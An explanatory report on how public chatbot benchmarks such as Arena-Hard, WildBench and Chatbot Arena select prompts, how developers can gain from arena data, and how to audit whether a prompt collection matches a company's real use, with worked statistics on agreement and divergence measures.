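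Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, so that readers can see which models' positions depend on presentation. They also propose that an arena test whether formatting itself wins votes by showing the same content with and without formatting.

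## Selecting hard prompts and training on the prompt pool

Many public prompts are clear and sincere but reveal almost nothing about which model is better, because every good model answers them well. Benchmark builders therefore keep only the hardest prompts. This makes differences between models easier to see, but it also changes the mix of prompts. Once developers have a pool of such prompts, they can also train on it.

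### Why easy prompts hide differences

Suppose model A beats model B on 60% of hard prompts, while each wins half the time on easy ones. If a fifth of the prompts are hard, A wins 52% overall. It takes about 2,400 votes to distinguish 52% from an even split with 95% confidence, but only about 96 to distinguish 60%. The 2,400 votes would include about 480 on hard prompts, five times as many as the evaluator would need using hard prompts alone, because the random outcomes on easy prompts obscure the evidence from the hard ones.

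A fifth is a realistic estimate of the share of crowdsourced prompts that are hard. In 2024, Li and colleagues had the open model Llama-3-70B label more than a million Chatbot Arena prompts on seven criteria, and about 20% met at least six. Those prompts became the leaderboard's Hard Prompts category, which ranks models by visitors' existing votes on them. Meta's small Llama-3-8B was about level with the original GPT-4 on English prompts in general, but fell well behind it on the hard ones.

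### How BenchBuilder picks 500 prompts

The seven criteria come from BenchBuilder, an automated procedure for turning a large collection of public prompts into a small, difficult test. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) started with 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and removed duplicates, non-English text and multi-turn conversations. Software then grouped the remaining prompts by meaning into about 4,000 topics.

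Next, GPT-4-Turbo gave each prompt one point for every criterion it met. GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled a sample of 75,000 arena prompts, and the table shows how often they met each criterion.

| Criterion | What the prompt must do | Share of arena prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world application | Relate to a practical use | 87.9% |
| Domain knowledge | Test knowledge of a particular field | 63.4% |
| Specificity | Ask for a well-defined output | 57.3% |
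| Technical accuracy | Need a precise, correct answer | 39.0% |
| Complexity | Have several parts or levels | 35.0% |
| Problem-solving | Need analysis and a worked-out solution | 34.9% |
| Creativity | Need a creative approach | 26.1% |

A slangy greeting scored zero, a question about who was US president in 1975 scored four, and a physics problem about an accelerating aeroplane scored six. Li and colleagues discarded every prompt that scored below six and every topic whose prompts averaged below five. They then chose 250 of the 500 or more remaining topics at random and took two prompts from each. The resulting test is called Arena-Hard-Auto, or Arena-Hard for short.

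To check GPT-4-Turbo's labels, they compared them with the majority vote of three other models on 200 prompts and found 85.6% agreement. The check used no human labels, so it would miss any mistake that the models share.

To test a new model, an evaluator has it answer all 500 prompts. GPT-4-Turbo, the judge, compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline, the original GPT-4. The judge first writes its own solution, then rates which answer is better on a five-point scale. It judges every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, because LLM judges can favour whichever answer comes first. A Bradley-Terry fit turns the 1,000 judgments into a score. The evaluation costs about $20 per model.

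### Separation and agreement

Li and colleagues wanted the test to distinguish between models and to rank them as people do. They measured separability as the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* defines agreement as the average score over the model pairs that the arena can separate. A pair scores 1 if the benchmark confidently ranks the two models in the same order as the arena, −1 if it confidently reverses that order, and 0 if it can't separate them.

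On 20 models, Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of model pairs, compared with 22.6% for MT-Bench and 85.8% for the arena itself, which had more than 10,000 votes per model. Agreement with the arena was 90.9% for Arena-Hard and 26.6% for MT-Bench. An ordinary rank correlation would have hidden most of this difference (0.93 for Arena-Hard and 0.90 for MT-Bench) because it ignores how uncertain each model's position is.

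Li and colleagues also tested random samples of prompts from the arena and from WildChat to see what the selection contributed. For the arena samples, GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair of answers only once.

| Prompts | Pairs separated | Agreement with arena | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, selected | 80.5% | 84.2% | 0.95 |
| Arena, random sample 1 | 74.7% | 57.5% | 0.65 |
| Arena, random sample 2 | 76.3% | 66.1% | 0.73 |
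| WildChat, selected | 86.7% | 88.6% | 0.92 |
| WildChat, random sample | 75.6% | 36.4% | 0.46 |

The random samples still separated about three quarters of the model pairs. Their main fault was ranking the models differently from the arena. This is odd, because a random sample of arena prompts has roughly the same mix as the arena, yet it predicted the arena's ranking worse than a deliberately different mix did.

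The most likely explanation is that GPT-4-Turbo, the judge, tends to agree with human visitors more on hard technical prompts, where an answer is often either right or wrong. On a prompt like "what is cake", the choice between answers is a matter of taste, and GPT-4-Turbo may prefer different answers than the visitors do. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is correct, filtering helps partly by removing prompts that an LLM judge grades badly, even if people ask them often.

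### How the filter changes the mix

With a cut-off of six, a prompt may miss only one of the seven criteria. Creativity is the rarest, and only 0.2% of the sampled arena prompts met all seven, so a typical selected prompt lacks creativity and meets the other six, including problem-solving and technical accuracy. A prompt that needs neither of those can score five at most. Li and colleagues' example of a creative request scored three; it asked for the opening of a story about a man who takes an iPhone to the 1930s. A request for a wedding toast would probably miss the cut-off too.

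Two separate counts allow a rough comparison of the topics in Arena-Hard and its source, though nobody has published shares for both under a single set of labels. LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* (November 2025) puts about 28% of all arena prompts under software and IT, 25% under writing, literature and language, and 17% under the sciences. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) classes more than 57% of Arena-Hard as coding and debugging. The dates and categories differ, but the filter seems to have roughly doubled the share of programming. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria may skew towards technical fields.

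A change of that size could reverse a close result. In the earlier invented example, A wins 60% of coding comparisons and 40% of the rest. With 28% coding prompts, A would win 45.6% overall and lose to B. With 57%, A would win 51.4%. Selecting prompts may therefore improve the individual test questions but make the set less representative of what people ask.

Arena Expert, which LMArena introduced in the same post, uses a language model to select prompts that show the reasoning or knowledge of an expert in their field. About 5.5% of prompts pass, compared with about a third that now count as hard. Software remains the largest category among the expert prompts, but mathematics replaces writing in second place, and the sciences are third. The skew towards software is much stronger in the Hard category.

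About 3.8% of all prompts are both expert and hard, and 1.7% are expert but not hard. The seven criteria therefore miss nearly a third of the expert prompts, and LMArena found that the missed ones are typically advanced but non-technical. One is about the miscommunication between a track crew and a network controller that led to a rail incident. A railway's safety office would want a model that handles such questions well, but Arena-Hard's filter tends to remove them.

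### WildBench and the original mix

Lin and colleagues tried to select difficult prompts without changing the mix of tasks. They started with a million WildChat conversations and removed very short and very long requests, conversations of more than five turns, toxic content, non-English text and near-duplicates. They also kept only the last conversation from each device, which limits the influence of heavy users.

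GPT-4-Turbo and two Claude models then rated each task's difficulty, and Lin and colleagues dropped only those that all three considered easy. They drew 1,500 tasks from the rest, keeping the category shares similar to those in WildChat. Human reviewers removed nonsensical requests, and 1,024 tasks remained.

This is a milder filter than BenchBuilder's. A difficult fiction prompt can pass it, because no rule requires technical accuracy. WildBench also keeps up to four earlier turns of a conversation, so its prompts average about 3,400 characters with that history included, compared with 406 in Arena-Hard.

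The task mix that Lin and colleagues call natural is natural only for WildChat. Low-activity WildChat users wrote far more fiction than Copilot users did, and a benchmark that copies WildChat's mix of categories has the same imbalance. Within each category, the tasks are also harder than what WildChat's users normally ask. For a company whose customers write emails, the share of writing tasks might be about right, but the tasks would be too elaborate.

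### Checking a benchmark against its own source

In their abstract, Li and colleagues report a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard and human preference. They measured it against the arena's English Hard Prompts leaderboard, which selects prompts by the same seven criteria and the same cut-off of six. Both sets of prompts also come from visitors to the same website. The main difference between the benchmark and the leaderboard used to validate it is that GPT-4-Turbo, rather than people, judges the benchmark's answers.

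The high agreement is good evidence that the LLM judge can stand in for voters on prompts of this kind, but not that the prompts resemble other people's. If arena visitors never asked about cooking, the judge's ranking and the voters' ranking could agree perfectly even though neither would reflect how well models answer cooking questions.

Checking WildBench against the arena is more informative, because WildBench's prompts come from another site. Among the six strongest models with results on every benchmark compared, WildBench's main score correlated at 0.98 with the arena's hard English ratings, compared with 0.91 for Arena-Hard. Lin and colleagues explain that both WildBench and the arena draw difficult tasks from real people on the web, but that nobody can match the two populations exactly because WildChat's users are anonymous and the arena doesn't publish all its data.

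Six models are too few to read much into the gap between 0.98 and 0.91. WildBench counts a narrow win as a tie when the winning answer is more than 500 characters longer. Lin and colleagues chose that threshold because it gave the highest correlation with the arena's ratings, so part of the agreement comes from how they designed the scoring. Two free websites are also a weak check on each other if both attract enthusiasts.

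### When discrimination is enough

Curators have a good reason to accept some loss of representativeness. LMSYS argues that developers use benchmarks mainly to choose between models, often versions of the same one, rather than to certify how well a model performs. A developer comparing two candidates learns nothing from a test on which they tie, and can't wait for thousands of votes on each version. For that purpose, a cheap test that predicts the long-run winner is more useful than a representative test that can't identify it.

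Harder prompts spread the scores out. When LMArena compared samples with equal numbers of votes, the top 30 models spanned 56 points on prompts in general, 66 on hard prompts and 84 on expert prompts. With those gaps, the first model would beat the thirtieth 58%, 59% and 62% of the time, respectively.

The argument works if the models tie on the prompts that the curators discard. The models then differ only on the hard prompts, so the model that does better on those also does better on any mix that includes some of them, although the filter exaggerates its lead. The argument fails if the easier prompts favour the other model.

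LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* shows that two models can switch places between general and expert prompts. In its ratings from December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1,460 on general prompts, five points behind Grok 4.1. On expert prompts it scored 1,545, 105 points ahead of Grok, which implies that it would win about 65% of votes between the two. If expert prompts make up 5.5% of the general ranking, Grok must have been slightly ahead on everything else, with about 51.6% of the votes. On these figures, a research hospital should choose Opus, but someone who wants a model for everyday questions has no reason to and may slightly prefer Grok.

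Discrimination also doesn't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. To study that question, OpenAI has compared deliberately difficult prompts with representative ones.

### Who receives the arena's prompts

An arena sends each visitor's prompt to a model, and many models run on their developer's own servers, so the developer can keep the prompt. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) used records of two million battles among 243 models to study which developers receive the most prompts. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the arena and, in the researchers' view, had appeared there too rarely.

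They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) had received a combined 29.7%. These figures are based on appearances in battles, so one prompt can count towards two companies. Developers whose models ran on someone else's servers could ask for only 20% of the data from their own battles.

The gap had several causes. On some days in early 2025, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of battles, while no model from the small company Reka ever exceeded 3.3%. Developers also collected more prompts with each unreleased model they entered. Singh and colleagues found 27 such models from Meta in the first three months of 2025. When Cohere went from one unreleased model to three, its share of the prompts collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

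### How the prompts repeat and change

Old prompts are useful for training only if new ones resemble them. LMArena has argued that models can't memorise its test because its prompts and visitors constantly change. Singh and colleagues checked this with 197,217 opening prompts that the arena sent to Cohere between November 2024 and April 2025. On average, 20% of a month's prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates of others, and 7.3% of December's prompts appeared again word for word in January. Including close paraphrases raises that to 9%.

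The arena's de-duplication reduces the benefit of memorising very common prompts, and most prompts in these data were also new. But a developer doesn't need exact repeats to choose training data. It is enough to know that visitors like riddles, short programs and questions in Russian.

The mix also shifts over longer periods, so recent data are more useful than old data. Russian rose from 1% of prompts in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when the arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, but had fallen back to 6.2% by January 2025.

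These shifts affect the ranking even if nobody trains on the prompts. Singh and colleagues simulated four models with different strengths on two kinds of task, and made the second kind more common halfway through. When they retired one model at that point, the final order changed, because the retired model's record came almost entirely from the old mix. In practice, 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, many without an announcement. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models. Its rating method corrects for how often each pair of models meets, but it can't show how a retired model would do on today's prompts.

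### Training on arena data

To measure how much a developer could gain, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a seven-billion-parameter base model from Cohere. All three had the same training length and settings, and only the examples differed. Arena battles made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples, and the rest came from Cohere's own mixture of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. Each version then answered the Arena-Hard prompts, and GPT-4o compared its answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

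| Arena share of training data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by a relative 112%, while the score on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gain is specific to the arena.

The first half of that experiment is convincing because the gain is large and came without any tuning of the training settings. But MMLU is a poor test of whether the gain is specific to the arena, because practice at open-ended chat is unlikely to improve multiple-choice answers about law or chemistry. The version with 70% arena data might also have written better replies to a bank's customers or to WildChat's users. To show overfitting, the experiment would have needed open-ended prompts from outside the arena.

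The result still matters to anyone who uses a public score to choose a model. If two models would serve a company equally well but only one has been trained on arena prompts, that one will probably score higher on Arena-Hard. The company would then choose it for a difference its customers might never notice.

### Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the 112% figure because it comes from Arena-Hard, which LMArena calls "not representative of Chatbot Arena". The objection is correct, since Arena-Hard uses 500 fixed prompts and an LLM judge instead of human votes. If the whole gain carried over to the live site, it would be worth about 204 rating points there. Neither side measured how much of it carries over, which they could have done by submitting the three versions to the arena.

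The reply fits poorly with how the same organisation promotes the benchmark. On its *Arena-Hard-Auto* page, LMArena recommends the benchmark to developers who are curious how their model might perform on Chatbot Arena, and cites its high correlation with the arena's ranking. The reply and the recommendation can both be true, because Li and colleagues measured the correlation across 20 existing models, and training a model on arena data could raise its benchmark score without raising its arena rating as much. But if the benchmark stops predicting arena ratings once developers train for it, it is of little use to the developers most likely to consult it.

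The two sides also disagree about private testing. A developer that tries many versions and publishes only the best benefits from luck, because the top score is partly due to favourable votes. Singh and colleagues simulated this and found gains of up to about 100 points. LMArena objects that the gain depends on how widely the simulated versions differ in quality, which Singh and colleagues chose. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

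Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069 with four other models between them. LMArena correctly points out that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary random variation, but a developer who can pick the higher score benefits until new votes correct it. To address this, Arena now marks a model's score as preliminary until the model has collected enough votes after release, according to *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, though developers may still test several versions.

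New votes on the chosen version remove the luck from its score, but the developer has still chosen the version that arena visitors like best. LMArena considers this a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Whether other users benefit depends on how closely their prompts and tastes match the visitors'.

### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download, its launch announcement gave an arena rating of 1,417 and attributed it to an "experimental chat version". Shortly afterwards, in April 2025, LMArena publicly criticised Meta, saying it should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The programmer Willison (2025) quotes both statements on his blog.

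That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. LMArena then added the downloadable version, which ranked around 32nd, below models that were many months old, as Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. They show long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoji, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

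The case shows a large difference in the live arena between two models from the same family, which the fine-tuning experiment lacked. But it doesn't show that Meta trained on arena prompts. Meta had tested 27 private versions beforehand, so it may have found a style that visitors liked by trial and error, and the two versions may have differed in other ways too. Visitors did prefer the experimental model's answers, so the votes weren't wrong. But anyone who chose Llama 4 because of its score of 1,417 would have downloaded a different model from the one that received the score.

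## How to audit what a prompt collection contains

Before testing any model, an evaluator can check whether a public collection of prompts resembles the prompts that matter to them. Suppose an electricity supplier is choosing a model for the chat window on its website, and wonders whether prompts from an arena would make a good test. An audit would go as follows:

1. Describe the target use precisely.
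2. Draw a random sample from the public collection and another from the target use.
3. Count the duplicates in the public collection, then remove them.
4. Measure how much of the collection comes from its heaviest contributors.
5. Label each sampled prompt by topic, intent, language, length and difficulty.
6. Compare the two sets of labels.
7. List the kinds of prompt that the target use contains and the public collection lacks.

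### Samples, copies and heavy contributors

"English messages that household customers will send to the website chat from January to March, each message counted once" specifies the target use's product, language, period and unit of counting. "Customer questions" is too vague because it leaves out these details, each of which can change the mix of messages.

The samples have to be random because public files are often sorted by date, and the first 1,000 rows may all come from one week. With 1,000 prompts drawn at random, the estimated share of any type will be within about three percentage points of the true share 95% of the time. Hicke and Tomlinson drew about 1,000 Copilot conversations from each day of a six-month period to describe its overall use. Sampling the same number each day stops one busy week from dominating, but it gives conversations from quiet days too much weight in the total.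 The supplier wants to count messages, so it should sample in proportion to traffic.

Duplicates are hard to spot in a sample. If a million-prompt collection contains 500 copies of one prompt, a random sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including two of them. The auditor should look for copies in the full collection. Exact copies are easy to find. To find near-copies, software can turn each prompt into a vector (a list of numbers that reflects its meaning) and flag pairs whose vectors are nearly identical. An auditor who removes the copies should also keep the original collection, since some repetition may belong in the test.

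Measuring the influence of heavy contributors also requires the full collection. The auditor can calculate what share of the prompts the most active 1% of contributors wrote, then recalculate the mix with at most one prompt per contributor. If the mix barely changes, heavy contributors have little effect on it. In WildChat the mix changed a great deal, and story generation was no longer the most common type of prompt. Hicke and Tomlinson excluded any address whose conversations spanned more than three countries, states or languages, to remove likely shared networks.

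### Why topic labels are not enough

*LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) shows what an audit would miss if it labelled only topics. The paper compares ClimaQA, a test of climate knowledge that language models generated from textbooks, with 6,070 climate questions that people had asked chatbots. Half of these questions came from ClimateQ&A, a specialised system for the French public, and the rest from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. A language model labelled each question's topic, intent and expected form of answer.

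The test's questions differed from users' questions in both topic and intent. Atmospheric science's share was about 63 percentage points higher in the test than among users, who also asked about policy and the energy transition. About 60% of the test's questions were factual lookups, roughly 40 points more than among users, who more often wanted advice or help with writing.

Liu and colleagues still found differences in intent and answer form when they looked only at atmospheric science, so matching the topics would not have solved the problem. The test mostly called for a single value, a brief statement or a multiple-choice answer, whereas users wanted paragraphs and lists. Similarly, an electricity supplier could find many public prompts about energy prices but none from people who want help disputing a bill.

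Liu and colleagues treat the three chat logs as evidence of what people need. The logs had very similar topic mixes, with cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means identical proportions. Each log covers only people who chose to use a particular service, so all three could share a bias, but that bias would have to be very large to explain a 63-point gap.

### Grouping prompts by meaning

One of the two main ways auditors label topics is clustering, in which software groups similar prompts and someone then names each group. Zheng and colleagues used clustering to produce the 20 topics in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

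They first dropped prompts shorter than 32 characters or longer than 1,536, then used software to turn the rest into vectors. Next, k-means placed 20 centre points among the vectors, assigned each prompt to the nearest centre, moved each centre to the average of its prompts, and repeated the last two steps until the groups stopped changing. GPT-4 then read the 100 prompts closest to each centre and summarised their common topic.

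Each of these choices affects the result. The length limits remove most greetings and long pasted documents, so neither can appear as a topic. The researchers set the number of groups at 20 in advance, while Chiang and colleagues' method split a different set of arena prompts into 600. The topic names describe the most typical prompts in each group and may fit the less typical ones poorly.

When Deng and colleagues put conversations in many languages on a single map, some clusters reflected language instead of subject, so they also made a separate map for each language. They used only the first message of each conversation because whole conversations produced less intuitive groups. They recommend their tool for exploring data, not for final measurements.

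Clustering is most useful for finding content nobody thought to look for. Staff at an electricity supplier wouldn't list "prompts for an image generator" as a likely topic, but a cluster of them would stand out on a map of WildChat. To compare two collections, an auditor can cluster them together and look for groups that come almost entirely from one of them.

### Sorting prompts into fixed categories

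The other approach, classification, starts from a fixed list of categories and has a model assign each prompt to one. This makes it easier to count prompts and compare collections, because "billing" means the same thing in both. The hard part is choosing good categories and checking that the model applies them correctly.

Wan and colleagues (2024) developed the method that Hicke and Tomlinson later adapted for Copilot and WildChat. GPT-4 reads conversations in batches of 200, proposes a list of categories and revises it with each batch. People then tidy the list, and GPT-4 uses it to label conversations. The researchers tested the labels on 400 English conversations with Bing's chatbot. Three people labelled each conversation, and the researchers used the majority label. When all three disagreed, a fourth person decided.

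They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If $p_o$ is the share of items on which two labellers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Two labellers who agree on 70% of conversations when chance alone would give 30% have a kappa of $0.4/0.7 \approx 0.57$. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0.

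| What the labellers chose | People with each other | GPT-4 with the people's consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Main intent | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Main subject | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| All intents that applied | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| All subjects that applied | 0.47 | 0.10 |

GPT-4 agreed with the consensus on main labels at least as well as people agreed with each other. This comparison slightly favours GPT-4, because a majority vote cancels out some individual mistakes and so is easier to agree with than a single person. Still, most of the remaining disagreement probably comes from conversations that people also find ambiguous. GPT-4 did much worse when asked for every label that applied, because it assigned too many, so an auditor should ask for one main label.

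Wan and colleagues also tried clustering the conversations and having GPT-4 name the clusters. This worked fairly well for subjects but poorly for intents. A request to explain a tariff and a request for a letter complaining about it use mostly the same words, so their vectors will be close together even though the customers want different things.

The figures 0.57 and 0.70 support Hicke and Tomlinson's results only indirectly, because they used a smaller model and their own lists of categories, though they kept close to the original instructions. They tested one new label themselves, which recorded whether the chatbot had completed the user's task. Two people agreed on it with a kappa of only 0.25, and the model's agreement with them was 0.29 and 0.12. Hicke and Tomlinson read WildChat conversations that the model had marked incomplete and found that many contained no task, just a message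 like "Hi". They decided to treat the label as a rough sign of how concrete the user's request was.

The electricity supplier should do a similar check on its own data. It could have two people label a few hundred prompts from each collection, without knowing which collection each prompt came from, to see how much to trust the model's labels.

### Putting a number on the difference

Once both samples have labels, the auditor can subtract one set of shares from the other. The easiest summary to interpret is the percentage of prompts that would have to change type to turn one mix into the other, because it also limits how far the overall score can be off. Researchers often report the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead. It compares each mix with the average of the two. If $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of type $k$ in the two collections and $m_k$ is their average, then

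$$\text{JSD} = \frac12\sum_k p_k \log_2\frac{p_k}{m_k} + \frac12\sum_k q_k \log_2\frac{q_k}{m_k}$$

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is measured in bits and reaches its maximum of 1 when the mixes have no types in common.

In the earlier invented example, coding made up 60% of prompts on the public site and 20% in the company. The average mix is 40% coding and 60% other prompts. The first sum is

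$$0.6\log_2\frac{0.6}{0.4} + 0.4\log_2\frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx 0.117$$

and the second is

$$0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.4} + 0.8\log_2\frac{0.8}{0.6} \approx 0.132$$

Half of each gives a divergence of about 0.125 bits, although 40% of the prompts would have to change type.

Some software reports the square root of the divergence, which is about 0.35 here. Some software uses natural logarithms, which give 0.086, or 0.29 after taking the square root. A reader who doesn't know which version a study used can't compare its figures with those from other studies.

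Hicke and Tomlinson seem to report the square root of the divergence. Their figure for the subjects in WildChat and those of Copilot's low-activity users is 0.28. Given the shares they publish for the two low-activity groups, the divergence itself can't be much above 0.2 bits, but its square root, calculated with natural logarithms, could well be 0.28. Their conclusion that WildChat is closer to Copilot's heavy users still holds, because taking square roots doesn't change the order. But their 0.28 isn't directly comparable with the 0.125 calculated above, so it doesn't show that WildChat and Copilot are more than twice as far apart as the invented mixes.

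Two random samples from the same collection will differ a little. With 30 categories and 1,000 prompts in each sample, chance produces a divergence of about 0.01 bits on average, and smaller samples produce more. An auditor can measure this background divergence by randomly splitting one collection in two and comparing the halves.

### Comparing prompts without categories

MAUVE compares two collections of text without a list of categories. It converts all the texts into vectors, clusters them together, and calculates the share of each collection in each cluster. It then compares each set of shares with mixtures of the two in various proportions and combines the results into a score between 0 and 1. A high score means the collections are similar, unlike a high Jensen-Shannon divergence, which means they differ.

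*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) used MAUVE to compare parts of WildChat in 192 settings. Its method, LENS, separates prompts by when people wrote them, by region, or by user group (how early people started using the site and how heavily they used it). Pairs of random samples from WildChat had an average MAUVE score of 0.96, which is the score to expect when there is no real difference.

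The study also tested how such differences affect training. It trained each of three base models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on prompts and replies from one part of WildChat. It then used GPT-4o as a judge to compare each trained model with a version trained on data from the same part as the test prompts. The last two columns show how often the model with mismatched training data lost and won.

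| Prompts separated by | Settings | Average MAUVE | Losses | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Region | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

These losses come from small models newly trained on one part of WildChat. They don't show that a leaderboard's order would change if its prompts came from another month or region, because the study didn't rank existing models on the different sets of prompts.

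The table also shows that a measure of how much prompts differ can poorly predict the effects of that difference. User groups were slightly more alike than time periods by MAUVE, but the losses for user groups were twice as high. This may be partly because both models in the time comparison had trained on some of the same earlier months.

The regional MAUVE score of 0.05 means that prompts from different places hardly overlapped. Such a low score is surprising for a collection restricted to English, and local culture may not be the main cause. One of the study's own examples, from Paris, is in French, so the language filter let some non-English prompts through. A few heavy users could also dominate the prompts from a single city. MAUVE doesn't show which prompts are responsible for the score, so someone has to read them to distinguish between these explanations.

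### Searching for missing prompts

The last step of the audit is to find what the public collection lacks. If a random sample of 1,000 public prompts contains none about faulty electricity meters, such prompts could still make up as much as 0.3% of the collection, which would be 3,000 prompts in a collection of a million. The supplier should search the full collection before concluding that it has no prompts on the subject.

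*BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for this purpose. The user describes a use case in ordinary words, and a language model writes three example test questions for it. The tool then finds the most similar items among about 70,000 from more than 20 sets of benchmarks, and another model call removes the obviously irrelevant ones. Because the tool needs only this description, someone without customer messages can still look for gaps.

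An LLM judge considered 87% of the items retrieved for the request to write a function in Python to be relevant, compared with 29% for Java and 10% for Go. Someone who infers skill in Go from a high "coding" score would therefore be relying mostly on tests of other languages. For stories, the share judged relevant ranged from 52% for historical fiction to 76% for fantasy.

These percentages are rough. Ten specialists in language technology also judged relevance, and their agreement was low (multi-rater kappas between 0.10 and 0.29), mostly because they disagreed about whether items were fully or only partly relevant. On one set of uses, the LLM judge gave an average relevance of 0.88 and the people gave 0.58. The gap between Python and Go is probably too large for such errors to explain, but a gap like the one between fantasy and science fiction (68%) may not be real.

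The best model can also differ between relevant items, depending on the kind of answer required. On Hinduism, some of the top models on a multiple-choice test came close to last on items that required the right continuation of a passage. The supplier should therefore check that the public prompts it finds are about electricity and require the same kind of answer as its customers' questions.

In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) use a model's internal activity to find concepts that a benchmark hardly covers. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept, such as cooking times or football. Another model writes a short description of each feature. The researchers run the benchmark's text through the first model, measure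 each feature's average response, and divide it by the average over all features. A very low result means that the benchmark hardly covers that feature's concept.

Across ten benchmarks, 314 features of Llama 3.1 8B, about 1%, were essentially missing. One of them responds when an assistant explains why it needs more information. The method also suggested that MMLU underrepresents certain historical events, and a keyword search confirmed that it has no questions about the Arab Spring or the Cuban Missile Crisis.

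For Chatbot Arena, the best-covered concepts included step-by-step mathematical explanations and numbered instructions. Checking facts and refusing inappropriate requests were among the least covered. But Bohacek and colleagues analysed the models' replies together with the prompts for this test, and models often number their steps even when nobody asks them to. The result therefore describes arena conversations better than what visitors want. The method also can't detect concepts that the model has no feature for, which probably include an electricity supplier's newest tariff.

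### What the benchmarks score

An audit can also examine which qualities of a reply count towards the score. For *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), two trained coders rated 16 benchmarks on eight such qualities. They gave a 0 if the benchmark did not cover the quality, a 1 if it covered it partly or incidentally, and a 2 if it measured it explicitly. The coders agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.87.

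| Quality | Chatbot Arena | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying unclear requests | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Letting the user steer how the model works | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Helping the user check the answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeping track of earlier messages | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Maintaining a shared understanding | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Repairing misunderstandings | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adapting to the individual user | 0 | 0 | 0 |
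| Reflecting a realistic workflow | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena but covers fewer of these qualities, because each prompt is a single message and visitors can't reply to the model's answers. WildBench includes earlier messages from real conversations but scores only one reply. So even a collection with the right prompts can leave out much of what customers care about, depending on how the evaluator uses it.

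None of the 16 benchmarks scores whether a reply helps the user check it, for example by citing evidence or admitting uncertainty. Arena visitors may still reward this indirectly by voting for replies that cite sources. The audit can't rule this out, because the coders worked from papers and documentation and counted only what a benchmark explicitly measures.

In a separate experiment with 180 conversations, Vishwarupe and colleagues instructed models to help users check their answers. Claude Opus 4.7's average score rose from 0.42 to 2.00, the maximum, while GPT-4o's stayed at 0.33. A company that needs checkable answers would learn little about this difference between models from the existing benchmarks.

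### Checking individual test questions

Test questions can be faulty even when the mix of prompts is representative. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent inspects each task's instructions, software environment and grading, then reports any problem with supporting evidence and a suggested fix. It found a major problem in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The share ranged from 13.2% for mathematics to 42.2% for safety.

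The best evidence that these findings are real comes from Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work. Its maintainers had independently proposed corrections for 21 problems, and the agent found 14 of them exactly and three more in part. Of the agent's 24 findings on the same tasks, 58% exactly matched a correction, and some of the others may be real problems that the maintainers missed. The 25.7% could therefore be too high because of false alarms or too low because of problems the agent overlooked.

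An earlier tool, described in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), did somewhat worse on a set of biology tasks. When Wang and colleagues gave both tools the same model, theirs found 62.5% of 24 known problems and the earlier one found 54.2%. On another benchmark, the earlier tool's developers tested it against 12 defects that their own audit had found and the benchmark's creators had confirmed. The creators' confirmation shows that these defects were real, but not how many others the tool missed.

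Faulty questions can change results. Removing the flagged tasks from Terminal-Bench 2 and from SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, raised average scores by nearly 10% and changed some models' rankings.

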